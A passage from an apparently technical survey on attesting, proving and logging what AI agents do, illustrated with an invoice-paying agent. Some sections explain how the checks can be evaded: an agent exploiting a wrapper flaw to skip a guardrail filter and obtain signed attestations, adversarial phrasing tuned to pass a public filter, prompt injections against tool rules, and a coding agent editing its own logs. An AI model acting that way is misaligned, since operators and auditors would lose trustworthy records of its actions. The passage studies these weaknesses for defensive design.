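The language models are outside the enclave too. The wrapper uses an external API to get answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Even Llama Guard 3 runs elsewhere, behind the API of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The measured "filter" is therefore code that sends text to OpenRouter and acts on the verdict. The wrapper can check the service's certificate to confirm it has reached the right company, but the certificate doesn't show which model the company ran. If OpenRouter replaced Llama Guard with a cheaper model, m would stay the same and all three checks would still pass.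 Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

Proof-of-Guardrail also gives little evidence about calls to remote tools. Suppose the bookkeeping agent answers, "I have paid the supplier 4,200 euros." The filter may have inspected the payment order before it went out, but d covers only the question and the answer, so the signed document doesn't contain the account number or the bank's reply unless the agent repeats them. The company has good evidence that the agent wrote this answer and that the wrapper submitted it to the filter, but it needs something from the bank as evidence of the payment.

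### A flaw in the wrapper

AWS's platform measures the wrapper once, when the enclave starts. OpenClaw can run many kinds of tools, and the developer supplies its configuration afterwards. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run its own commands inside the enclave, the agent could contact the bank without going through the proxy. The filter would not check the payment order, and no signed document would record the payment.

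The agent could also send text of its choice to the attestation server, which signs data included in a request. The resulting document would have a valid signature, the expected measurement and a matching hash, even though the text had never passed through the filter.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might bypass the filter this way. They suggest that the wrapper accept only prompts, not executable code, from the developer. That removes the easiest route, but a prompt can still instruct the agent to use a tool that runs commands, so the wrapper would have to restrict the tools as well. They also say that the wrapper itself must be free of such vulnerabilities, which is hard to ensure for an image that includes a Linux kernel, Node.js and Python. Publishing the source lets experts search it for flaws, but an ordinary user won't do that.

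### A filter that ran and an answer that is safe

An answer can be unsafe even when its proof is valid, because the filter makes mistakes even when nobody bypasses it. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe texts, and 59% of the texts it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.56 (a perfect filter would score 1). Loki did better at recognising false claims, with an F1 of 0.76.

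A dishonest developer can also get past the filter deliberately. The filter has to be public so that users can check its measurement, so the developer can run a private copy and try thousands of phrasings until one gets through. The developer then writes a system prompt that makes the agent produce such phrasings. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with false advice and presents a genuine proof each time. The proof might make the deception more effective, because people could mistake it for a guarantee of the advice.

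The Proof-of-Guardrail paper therefore warns against advertising the proof as proof of safety and recommends that users insist on filters that researchers have tested well. Otsuka and colleagues also note that attestation can't show whether an agent's intent was legitimate. Proof-of-Guardrail does stop the simpler fraud of claiming to run a filter without running it, because a developer without the wrapper can't produce the proof.

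### Measuring the model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) includes the language model itself in the evidence. In this design, a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other send encrypted files to a Nitro enclave. The provider sends the model, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The enclave hashes all three, runs the test and signs a document that ties the hashes to the score. A public log stores this document.

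Later, an enclave loads the model for ordinary use and stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Each reply comes with a document that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the test score. If the invoice agent used such a model, the company could tell which model wrote the instruction to pay 4,200 euros. Proof-of-Guardrail can't show this.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which Schnabl and colleagues compressed to fit in the enclave's memory. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor:

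| | Enclave | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Speed in tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

A 200-token reply would take almost two minutes in the enclave and one second on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues state that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the graphics processor, but that ratio matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave ($2.61), and their price for the enclave gives a ratio of about 48. They expect a version on graphics processors with protected memory to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

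A good score on fixed questions still doesn't guarantee good behaviour on an invoice that contains a prompt injection. The evidence also ends at the model's reply, so it doesn't show what any tool then did in response.

### Several agents in one protected machine

An agent also depends on its code, rules and tools. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that includes most of these in one attested identity. Its core, the Trusted Agent Platform, runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would take about 18 seconds per startup, and AMD's processors allow only about 500 such machines per server.

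Measuring everything again for each request would also be slow. Omega first attests the platform, then measures each agent, model and rule set once and stores the hashes. For each request, it adds hashes of the input, the user's rules and the result, together with the user's nonce. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Once the hashes are stored, each further request takes only about 0.2 seconds for its input and output.

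Omega also checks every tool call against the rules, in a component that the agent can't reach. For example, the company could allow one call to the bank's transfer function, for at most 5,000 euros. A tamper-evident log records the calls and the decisions, and the user receives the relevant entries with the result. This is more direct evidence of the operation than a hash of the agent's answer, because it includes the request that the platform sent.

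Bodea and colleagues tested the rules against five kinds of prompt injection, using imitation tools. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases without the rules and in none with them. For one kind, an injected instruction to add 1,000 to every transfer, the rule only requires the user to confirm, so the protection depends on the user noticing the wrong amount. Blocking an attack also didn't always lead to the correct tool call. The best of three models made the correct call in 99% of cases without an attack, 71.2% under attack without the rules, and 81% under attack with them.

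The prototype ran without the hardware separation between agents and platform or the measured start-up that the design calls for. Bodea and colleagues proved formally that a valid report implies a genuine Omega system computed the result, but they assumed that the hardware's attestation works correctly and that measured components behave properly. One of their sample rules, as printed, shows the weakness of the second assumption. It is supposed to limit purchases through a tool called "buy_item", but it counts calls to "but_item". The system would measure and attest this rule as readily as a correct one. Outside services aren't part of the trusted system, so Omega's log can show the payment order but not what the bank did with it.

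### Attesting graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware, so a quote from the main processor doesn't cover them. NVIDIA's H100 can issue its own report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025) reconstructed how this works, partly by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip, because much of the system is secret.

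The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The GPU signs the report with a key derived from firmware measurements and a secret that NVIDIA burns into the chip. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA, checks with NVIDIA's servers that none has been revoked, and compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA supplies. The check therefore relies on one company for the chip, the certificates and the reference values.

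The records describe the GPU's firmware and settings, so the report doesn't identify the language model the GPU is running. Software in the confidential virtual machine has to measure the model and link the two kinds of evidence. Omega links them by including a hash of the GPU's report in the main processor's report, next to the nonce. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system that attests single operations on a model, such as answering a query, and includes the GPU's evidence. The system also uses a hash function that can cover a very large dataset on an untrusted disk, even when the program reads it in random order.

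Gu and colleagues found that the GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the contents of their commands but leave most of the control data readable. An attacker who controls the host could alter this data to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which may partly undermine the integrity of the computation. They couldn't assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

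*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 also leaves its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, and that the next generation encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the newer arrangement, in which a remote party checks the reports from both processors together and the GPU releases its session keys only after the checks succeed. Better encryption makes it harder to interfere with the model while it runs, but doesn't give the company any more information about the payment.

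In their survey *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) likewise place outside tools and services beyond the attested boundary. They find that no established framework yet combines the available parts to protect a complete agent. Chains of agents are one open problem. If the bookkeeping agent hands the payment to a second agent at another firm, the company needs evidence about both machines, proof that the message between them was genuine and recent, and some way to tell which agent chose the account number.

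## Evidence from the other end of the call: Verifiable Execution Traces

An attested platform can show which payment order an agent sent, but not what the bank did with it. The bank's reply records this, but it arrives on a machine the operator controls, and the operator can edit the saved copy. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prove to an outsider what a web service replied, without changing the service. The main adversary in its Verifiable Execution Traces (VET) framework is the agent's host, which is the operator in the invoice example.

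The paper is motivated by agents that the public believes are independent, such as AI fund managers and arbitrators. Grigor and colleagues cite posts on X accusing developers of writing messages in their agents' names for profit, or of manipulating outputs to advertise crypto tokens. Outsiders could not check whether an agent or its developer had written a given message.

### Vigna's traces for mobile agents

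The idea of checking an agent by its trace dates from the 1990s, when researchers worked on mobile agents, programs that move between computers while running, for example to compare prices at several shops. Vigna (1997), in *Protecting Mobile Agents through Tracing*, proposed it at a workshop, and a book chapter, *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (1998), followed. Zwierko and Kotulski, in *Security of mobile agents*, explain the method:

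1. Each host logs the statements that the agent executes there.
2. The host signs the entries that depend on information from outside the program, such as a price.
3. When the agent finishes there, the host hands over a hash of the log, so it can't rewrite the log later.
4. If a result looks suspicious, the agent's owner requests the log and checks whether the agent's code could have executed those statements.

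A shop could still quote an inflated price, but it couldn't deny the quote afterwards. The logs were large, and the owner examined them only after becoming suspicious. Hohl (1999), in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, modified the method so that the next host checks each execution immediately.

Vigna's check works because an ordinary program takes the same steps whenever it gets the same inputs. A language model may take different steps, and the auditor usually can't rerun a model that belongs to a supplier. VET replaces the rerun with proofs of where each reply came from.

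### Agents, tools and traces in VET

Grigor and colleagues write Σ* for the set of all strings of text and build four definitions on it:

- A tool is a function from Σ* to Σ*. It takes a text input x and returns a text result r.
- The core is the language model. Given the transcript h of everything so far, it returns Core(h) = (y, C), where y is a text and C is a set of tool calls. Each call names a tool t and an input x.
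- An agent is a pair (Core, 𝒯), where 𝒯 is the set of tools that it may use.
- An execution trace is the sequence τ = ((y₀, T₀), (y₁, T₁), …, (yₙ, Tₙ)), where Tⱼ lists the calls in step j together with their results, as triples (t, x, r).

The invoice agent's trace might have three steps:

| Step | Text y | Tool t | Input x | Result r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I'll read the invoice." | read_file | invoice.pdf | The invoice for 4,200 euros |
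| 1 | "The amount is within my limit." | pay | 4,200 euros, the supplier's account | "Accepted", with a transaction number |
| 2 | "I have paid the supplier." | none | | |

An output m is authentic if it appears in a valid trace as a text or as a tool input. The payment order in step 1 therefore counts as an output, and the bank could demand proof of its origin before paying.

### Soundness, completeness and privacy

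The operator's software computes a proof π = Prove(m, τ). The auditor's software then runs Verify(m, π), which returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The framework sets three requirements.

Soundness means that an operator can't get a false output accepted. For any attacker with realistic computing power who produces a pair (m, π),

Pr[m is not authentic and Verify(m, π) = 1] ≤ negl(λ)

where λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ.

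Completeness means that the auditor's software accepts every honest proof:

Pr[Verify(m, Prove(m, τ)) = 1] = 1

for every valid trace τ that contains m. This is the usual meaning in cryptography, and it has nothing to do with the auditor's question of whether any action is missing. A scheme can be complete in this sense even if the operator hides half of the agent's payments.

The proof can offer two levels of privacy. Minimal disclosure hides particular values, such as a password. With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor learns only that m is authentic.

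In a footnote, Grigor and colleagues require an "authentic" m to come from an actual run. Without this requirement, almost any text could count as authentic, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and almost any text has some tiny chance of appearing in a valid trace. The definition still allows other runs.

### The Agent Identity Document

To check a trace, the auditor has to know which model and tools the agent should have used. An Agent Identity Document (AID) lists them, with the method for verifying each one. For a model behind a web API, the entry contains the web address, the protocol version, the public key of the notary that will sign the evidence, and the hashes of two small functions. One turns the transcript into a web request, and the other extracts the answer from the reply. The agent's identifier is Hash(AID), so changing the model or the notary changes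 the identifier.

The auditor's software checks the proof for each component and then checks that the components' records are consistent with each other. For example, the invoice text returned in step 0 must appear in the transcript that the model received in step 1. These consistency checks prevent an operator from combining a genuine approval of one invoice with a genuine payment of another.

Grigor and colleagues prove that if each component's proof is sound, the combined scheme is sound, but only against attackers that every component can resist. If an attacker can break the hardware that protects one tool, the proof for the whole agent fails against that attacker.

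They also assume that the outside services behave as specified. As with Proof-of-Guardrail, an authenticated reply doesn't show which model the service ran. If the company keeps its system prompt secret, the auditor can't compare the prompt with the declared request format, so the company would need an additional proof that the hidden prompt matches a published hash.

### How a Web Proof works

Websites and APIs normally encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. The client and the server share secret session keys, which they use to encrypt messages and to compute tags that reveal alterations. The client can therefore write a false reply and compute a correct tag for it, so the company's saved copy of the bank's reply doesn't prove to an auditor what the bank sent.

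A Web Proof, or notarised TLS transcript, divides the client's side of the session between the company and a notary:

1. The company's software connects to the bank. The company and the notary each hold a share of the session keys, and neither can complete the session alone. They use multi-party computation, a technique for calculating a joint result without revealing one's own input.
2. They encrypt the payment order together and send it. The bank receives an ordinary HTTPS request from the company.
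3. The bank's encrypted reply arrives. Only the company learns what it says, and by then it can no longer substitute a different reply.
4. The notary signs a commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of the session without revealing them.
5. The company opens selected parts of the commitment for the auditor, such as the amount, the account number and the bank's answer. It leaves the password closed.
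6. The auditor's software checks the notary's signature, confirms that the server was the bank's, and compares the opened parts with the commitment.

The notary does not learn the text or which server the company contacted. The auditor's phone needs the notary's public key but does not have to contact the bank.

The evidence depends on the notary being independent of the company. Together, the company and the notary hold everything the client would hold in an ordinary session, so they can forge the bank's reply if they collude. TLSNotary, which Grigor and colleagues used, lets anyone run a notary, so an auditor shouldn't accept one that the company runs. The Ethereum Foundation operates a public notary. Several organisations could also share the role, or the notary could run in a TEE.

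### TEE proxies and proofs of computation

A proxy in a TEE can provide similar evidence. The company sends the payment order to the proxy, which forwards it to the bank, receives the reply and signs both. Attestation shows that the proxy runs the expected code. The exchange is nearly as fast as a direct call, but the proxy handles the password unencrypted, so an attacker who can read the TEE's memory could steal it. The bank also sees a login from an unfamiliar data centre, which it might block. Grigor and colleagues recommend proxies for public data such as market prices, and Web Proofs for anything that requires a secret.

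Both techniques show what a server sent, but not how the server produced it. A zero-knowledge proof of computation shows that a particular program turned an input into an output. It reveals no secret data, such as a model's weights, and the checker does not have to rerun the program or trust a notary or a chip. Grigor and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes 100 to 10,000 times as much work as the original calculation, and cite one that took about 15 seconds for an image classifier with 61,000 parameters.

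Research has moved beyond models of that size:

- A widely used comparison system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Checking the proof takes 2.4 seconds.
- *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token on a graphics processor for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 15 to 24 seconds. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, although the paper credits another system, FlashProve, with similar speeds and zero-knowledge.
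- Without a graphics processor, even a small model is slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 16 tokens of text, on 32 processor threads.

Another obstacle besides speed is that a company that rents its model through an API can't produce such a proof, because it has neither the weights nor the intermediate results. The model's supplier would have to produce one for each reply.

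*Binding Agent ID* (2025) combines the two kinds of evidence. It joins a proof of a TLS session's origin to a zero-knowledge proof that the agent's program processed the session's data correctly, so an operator couldn't feed the program an invented bank reply.

### How much delay Web Proofs add

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for five models on a rented server with four virtual processors. Each request added 500 bytes and each reply about 1 kilobyte. Their own notary was in a data centre 5 milliseconds away and accepted up to 64 kilobytes per session in each direction.

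| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The paper's main claim about overhead is that it is "typically under 3×". The overhead is 1.2× to 1.8× for the first messages in the table, but 1.9× to 7.9× by the 32nd, when only Claude Sonnet stays below 3×. A full 32-message session with Claude Haiku took 136 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as 32 direct calls, so the claim is fair as an average for that model.

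The delay grows because an agent resends the whole conversation to the model with every request, and the notary has to process all of it. The model's size makes little difference. At first, Grigor and colleagues used one long session per server, but setting it up took almost 10 seconds and the session had room for only six messages. They then opened a new, slightly larger session for each message while the previous one was still in use, which cut the set-up time to 1.5 seconds.

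This change doesn't remove the size limit. With 1.5 kilobytes added per exchange, the conversation would outgrow 64 kilobytes after about 43 messages, and an agent that reads long documents would reach the limit much sooner. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older parts of the conversation. Running the notary in a TEE added another 12% to the session's duration. All these times were measured over fast connections between data centres, so a laptop on an office or mobile network would probably take longer.

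A payment order is a single short exchange, so the relevant figures are in the first-message column. The extra 0.6 to 1.1 seconds would hardly matter for an invoice.

### A trading agent with proofs

To test the framework, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, an agent that trades crypto assets. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket through a TEE proxy, because these data are public. It then gets a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 and records it with a Web Proof, because the request contains an API key and may contain a private prompt. It sends the trade, with the proofs, to CoW Swap, a decentralised exchange.

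A decision with a Web Proof took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the request to Claude also went through the proxy (20 runs each). The difference doesn't matter for an agent that trades periodically. The paper doesn't report whether the trades made money or whether anyone attacked the system.

An outsider can check whether VeriTrade has left any trades unproven, but can't do the same for the invoice agent because bank payments aren't publicly listed. A decentralised exchange settles its trades on a public blockchain, so the outsider can list every trade from the agent's account and look for any without a proof.

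### What the operator can still do with the invoice

With a Web Proof of the call to the bank, the auditor can read the amount and account number the bank received and the answer it sent. If the agent recorded "paid" after the bank had rejected the order, the proof would contradict the agent's record. Evidence from a TPM or an attested filter could not show this, because the reported outcome would still come from the agent's software.

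The company still chooses which proofs to hand over. Grigor and colleagues call their result authentication of outputs and distinguish it from "host-independent autonomy", in which the host couldn't influence the agent by withholding, delaying or selecting outputs. They leave that to future work.

Suppression is the simplest problem. If the agent makes two payments to the supplier, the company can discard the proof of one and deliver the proof of the other, which will pass every check.

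The company can also repeat a run until it likes the result. Suppose the model approves a doubtful invoice with probability p, and the company runs it n times. The chance of at least one approval is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of approval, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one. At about 2.5 seconds per attempt, all 20 take less than a minute, and the company submits only an approval, with a genuine proof. A notary could expose the discarded attempts by numbering each agent's sessions, but VET includes no such count.

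The company can also avoid the declared tools. An employee could pay from the same account through the bank's website, or a second agent could use another bank. The bank could prevent the first by refusing any order without a valid proof, but it can't control accounts at other banks.

The company also supplies the invoice. The PDF is a local file, so a Web Proof can't show where it came from unless the agent downloaded it from the supplier's server in a notarised session. The scheme also doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent, so the company could present last month's payment as this month's, although a date and transaction number in the bank's reply would reveal the reuse.

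The auditor can reduce the first problem by asking for the bank's account statement instead of proofs of single payments. The company could open the statement in a session with a notary that the auditor chose. The auditor would have to insist on seeing the whole statement, because a second payment could be in a part the company doesn't reveal.

### Receipts signed by the service

A notary is necessary only because the bank doesn't sign its replies. If it did, the auditor could check the signature directly. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello for such receipts. With the invoice, it would work as follows:

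1. The agent presents an access token to the bank. The token's issuer has signed it, and it contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner.
2. The bank checks the token, then carries out or refuses the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the order and the reply, the result ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public Merkle-tree log with independent witnesses.
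5. The owner hashes the token, searches the log for receipts with that hash, verifies them and decrypts them.

The important difference from a Web Proof is that the operator can't stop the bank from publishing a receipt in step 4, whereas it can discard a Web Proof of a payment it regrets. The operator also can't access the bank's signing key, unlike the key in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), where the agent's own runtime signs.

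Figuera assumed an owner who doesn't trust the operator. In the invoice example, the company is both, so it holds the only key that can decrypt the receipts. An auditor who knew the token could count its receipts by looking for its hash, which is readable in the log. Payments made with another token would appear under another hash. The auditor couldn't read the receipts' contents. Figuera sketches an extension that encrypts each receipt for a second reader, such as a regulator, but hasn't built it.

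Receipts also don't guarantee a complete or accurate record. An action that reaches no participating service leaves no receipt, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. The log could return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and all ten would pass verification. Sigstore's Rekor, the public log that Figuera chose for the first version, may not support searches by token hash without extra software. An owner who needs every receipt would have to download the whole log, query several independent logs, or get a signed statement from the log that the list is complete.

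Receipts require negligible storage and computation. Each takes up 467 bytes, and on an Apple laptop, creating one took 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. At the slightly slower batch rate, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These figures come from a simulated log and leave out network delays, but a bank could submit receipts in the background.

Services have no reason to issue such receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and finds no law, commercial pressure or customer demand that would change this. The service has to manage a signing key and publish records, while most of the benefit goes to its customers. A signed receipt also gives a customer evidence against the service in a dispute. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, that payment systems could refuse to settle without them, or that customers might pay more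 for services that issue them.

His claim that no other system has Sello's combination of features rests on his own comparison with seven projects. In that comparison, his table lists Signet, the closest of them, as lacking receipts signed by the called service, but he also writes that Signet's tool servers sign responses with their own keys. The public log and the encryption for a separate owner still distinguish Sello.

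### What payment schemes add

Service-signed receipts have come closest to practical use in payments. The x402 protocol lets an agent pay for a web resource without an account. The server answers the first request with its payment terms and the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent pays, usually through a facilitator that settles the transaction, and receives the resource. One drawback, according to a draft at the IETF, is that an auditor can't validate a stored receipt without contacting the facilitator.

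An optional extension, which x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* documents, has the server sign two statements that anyone can check with its public key:

| | Signed offer | Signed receipt |
|---|---|---|
| When | With the demand for payment | With the paid resource |
| Resource's address and payment network | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and recipient | Yes | No |
| Payer | No | Yes |
| Time | When the offer expires | When the server issued the receipt |
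| Blockchain transaction | No | Optional, off by default |
| Hash of the delivered content | No | No |

The receipt alone doesn't show how much the agent paid. A checker has to pair it with an offer, but the supplied function compares only the address, the network, the payer and whether the receipt is less than an hour old. If the server made two offers for the same resource at different prices, the receipt would match both. Including the transaction's identifier solves this, because anyone can then look up the amount on the blockchain. Receipts omit the identifier by default for privacy.

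x402's documentation also describes receipts as proof of delivery. But without a hash of the content, a server that sends an empty file with a success code can issue the same receipt as one that sends the right data. The receipt shows that the server acknowledged the payment and claims to have responded.

*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), an internet draft from July, covers payments from the operator's side. The operator signs a hash-chained record of each action, much as in the other drafts, and must record blocked, refused and failed actions as well as successful ones. Msebenzi concedes, as some of the other drafts do, that a valid signature doesn't make a record true.

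Its new idea is a payment reference, a hash of selected fields from the payment's settlement record, which the operator would include in the signed action record. An auditor could then start from a list of settled payments, which the operator doesn't write, and look for the action record that belongs to each one. The operator would have to explain any payment without a matching record. Msebenzi describes this only as a design, and no software yet produces the reference. The draft postpones the exact format until somebody has confirmed, for each payment scheme, which fields real transactions contain. Nobody has yet done this for any scheme, including x402, the intended first case.

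## Recorders outside the agent's reach: Accountable Virtual Machines and Agentic Process Evidence

Few services sign receipts, and many of an agent's actions, such as editing a file on a laptop, involve no outside service. In both cases, evidence has to come from the operator's side, and it is stronger if the agent can't write or alter it. One older design lets an auditor rerun the whole machine from a log of its inputs. Newer designs have a separate program collect and sign the agent's calls.

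### Replaying a whole machine

Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, designed a way to check software on a machine that somebody else controls. The software runs in an accountable virtual machine (AVM), whose hypervisor keeps a log. They call a machine correct if a reference machine could produce the same network output from the same starting state and the same network input. For the invoice agent, a check would work as follows:

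1. The company and the auditor agree on an image of the virtual machine, which includes the operating system and the agent program with its limit of 5,000 euros.
2. The hypervisor logs every network message and every other input that the software couldn't compute for itself, such as clock readings. If an input arrives unprompted, the hypervisor also logs the exact point in the program where it arrived.
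3. The hypervisor attaches a signed hash of the log, called an authenticator, to each outgoing message. The recipient keeps it.
4. The auditor collects the authenticators, requests the log and checks that the two agree.
5. The auditor starts a copy of the agreed image, feeds it the logged inputs at the same points and compares its outputs with the log. Any difference counts as a fault.

The log is a hash chain. Each authenticator contains the number and hash of the message's log entry and a signature over both, so everyone who receives a message from the machine also becomes a witness to its log.

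The auditor doesn't have to trust the hypervisor. Suppose the company removes the spending limit and the agent orders a payment of 6,000 euros. The bank holds an authenticator for that message, so the company can't leave it out of the log. If the log includes it, the replay fails because the auditor's copy still has the limit and won't send the order on any input. The method therefore needs no TPM or TEE, and a third party with the same log and authenticators can repeat the check.

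### Cheating in Counterstrike

Haeberlen and colleagues tested a prototype on Counterstrike, an online shooting game whose players often cheat. They examined 26 cheats from discussion forums and found that players had to install all of them inside the virtual machine, which would make the replay diverge. A cheater could rebuild 22 of them to avoid this, for example by running an aiming aid on the host and sending false mouse movements into the virtual machine. Replay would catch the other four in any form, because they make the game do something no correct copy could do, such as fire more rounds than the player has.

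The researchers ran only four of the 26 cheats. In each case the cheater's audit failed and the honest players' audits passed. The figure of 26 out of 26 therefore comes mostly from studying how the cheats work.

| | Without the AVM | With the AVM |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 158 | 137 |
| Round trip on a local network | 0.19 ms | About 5 ms |
| Traffic sent by the hosting machine | 22 kbit/s | 215.5 kbit/s |
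| Compressed log | None | 148 MB an hour |
| Time to audit a log of 2,216 seconds | Not applicable | 2,031 seconds |

Traffic rose almost tenfold because the game sends many tiny packets and the AVM signs each one. An invoice agent sends fewer and larger messages, so its overhead should be lower. Its audits should also be faster than the original run, because replay skips periods when the processor was idle, and an agent spends much of its time waiting for a model. But the auditor can't use a phone, because the audit needs a computer that can run the same virtual machine.

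Auditors can save time by replaying only the parts of the log between selected snapshots. In a test with a database server, each snapshot took about 5 seconds to record and included a memory copy of about 530 MB. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend such spot checks where faults recur and a single fault does little harm. A fraudulent payment may happen only once, so an auditor looking for one would want to replay the full log.

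The log also contains enough to reconstruct everything the machine did and recover any bank password it used, so a company may be reluctant to hand it over.

Replay can't detect a bug in the agreed software, since the auditor's copy has the same bug. It also can't verify local inputs. If an employee copies a forged invoice onto the machine from a USB stick, the auditor's copy receives the same invoice and pays it too.

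The design relies on senders to sign their network messages. Banks and model suppliers don't normally do this, so the company could log an invented model reply that names a different account. The auditor's copy would process this reply correctly and send the payment to that account. Haeberlen and colleagues left communication with parties outside the scheme to future work. For an agent with a rented model, a Web Proof of each model reply could replace the missing signatures.

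### Why a model's output doesn't repeat

An exact replay requires every unrecorded step to give the same result, but a language model's choices are partly random. If a model had a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each step, a 200-token reply would come out the same in only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of reruns.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that a seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service, or even a local one, will repeat its output exactly. The supplier may have replaced the model since the payment, and a local model can still be affected by the rounding differences Sokolov describes. The AVM prototype also supports only one processor core, and replaying several cores has much higher overhead.

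Rerunning the tools would be worse, because the agent would pay the supplier again. Recorders for agents therefore store the replies of models and tools and return them during replay. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each stored model reply by a hash of the full request, including the system prompt, model name and tool definitions, so an identical request gets the stored reply.

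A changed program may send a request that has no stored reply. *Replayable Financial Agents* calls for an explicit rule for this case. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that ends the replay with an error at any divergence. This strict rule suits an auditor, because a more lenient one could hide the difference the replay is supposed to find.

A successful strict replay shows that the agent's program takes the same steps when it gets the same replies. *The Log is the Agent* calls this a proof that the run is reproducible, but the replay never calls the model, so it can't show that the model produced those replies.

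### What an auditor can still replay

Ordinary code that acts on a model's output can still be fully checked. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with agents that develop financial trading strategies. The researchers saved the model's proposal from each run, then reran the code that validates the strategy and decides whether to authorise it. They reproduced the decision in all 44 runs when the files were organised by stage and linked to one another. When the same files were not organised and linked this way, a language model acting as auditor found 43.2% of the requested evidence and could replay none of the decisions.

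In the same way, the invoice auditor could rerun the 5,000-euro limit check on the stored output "pay 4,200 euros". This would show whether the approved check allows the payment, even though the auditor can't repeat the model's choice.

An auditor who has the model's weights and the random seed can also check the model's output. *DiFR* (2025) relies on each token depending only on the seed and the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens. The checker feeds the recorded text through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and tests whether each token is consistent with the seed and scores, allowing for small numerical differences. Some suppliers speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for a large one to accept or reject. They would also have to record how each token was produced. The method suits models with published weights, but a company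 that rents a closed model can't use it without the supplier's help.

### Agentic Process Evidence

A less ambitious alternative to replay is a separate collector that records the agent's calls as they happen and signs the record, without anyone having to rerun anything. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose such a design for JFrog, which sells storage for software packages. Their main example is a coding agent whose work ends in a commit, a saved set of changes to source code.

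The collector can attach to the agent's harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, in three ways:

| Attachment | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks, which the harness triggers at set events | Prompts, tool calls and replies | Anything for which the harness triggers no event |
| The harness's own transcript | Whatever the harness wrote down | Entries that someone changed before the collector read them |
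| A proxy between the agent and its models and tools | Requests and replies that pass through it | Connections that take another route |

When the commit is ready, the collector uploads the session logs to a registry. It then signs a statement that contains the commit's identifier, a SHA-256 hash of each log, the harness, the responsible person and the result. The statement can also list the models, tools and human reviewers. Before the code goes into use, a gate looks up the statement for that commit, checks the signature and the hashes, and applies the company's rules. If the statement is missing, the gate blocks the commit.

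Kainan and Hershman keep the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools can't reach them. A coding agent can usually run shell commands, often under the same user account as its harness. If the log and key were stored in that account, the agent could edit the log and sign the edited version. With both out of reach, a prompt injection can still make the agent do something harmful, but the agent can't delete the log entry for that action afterwards.

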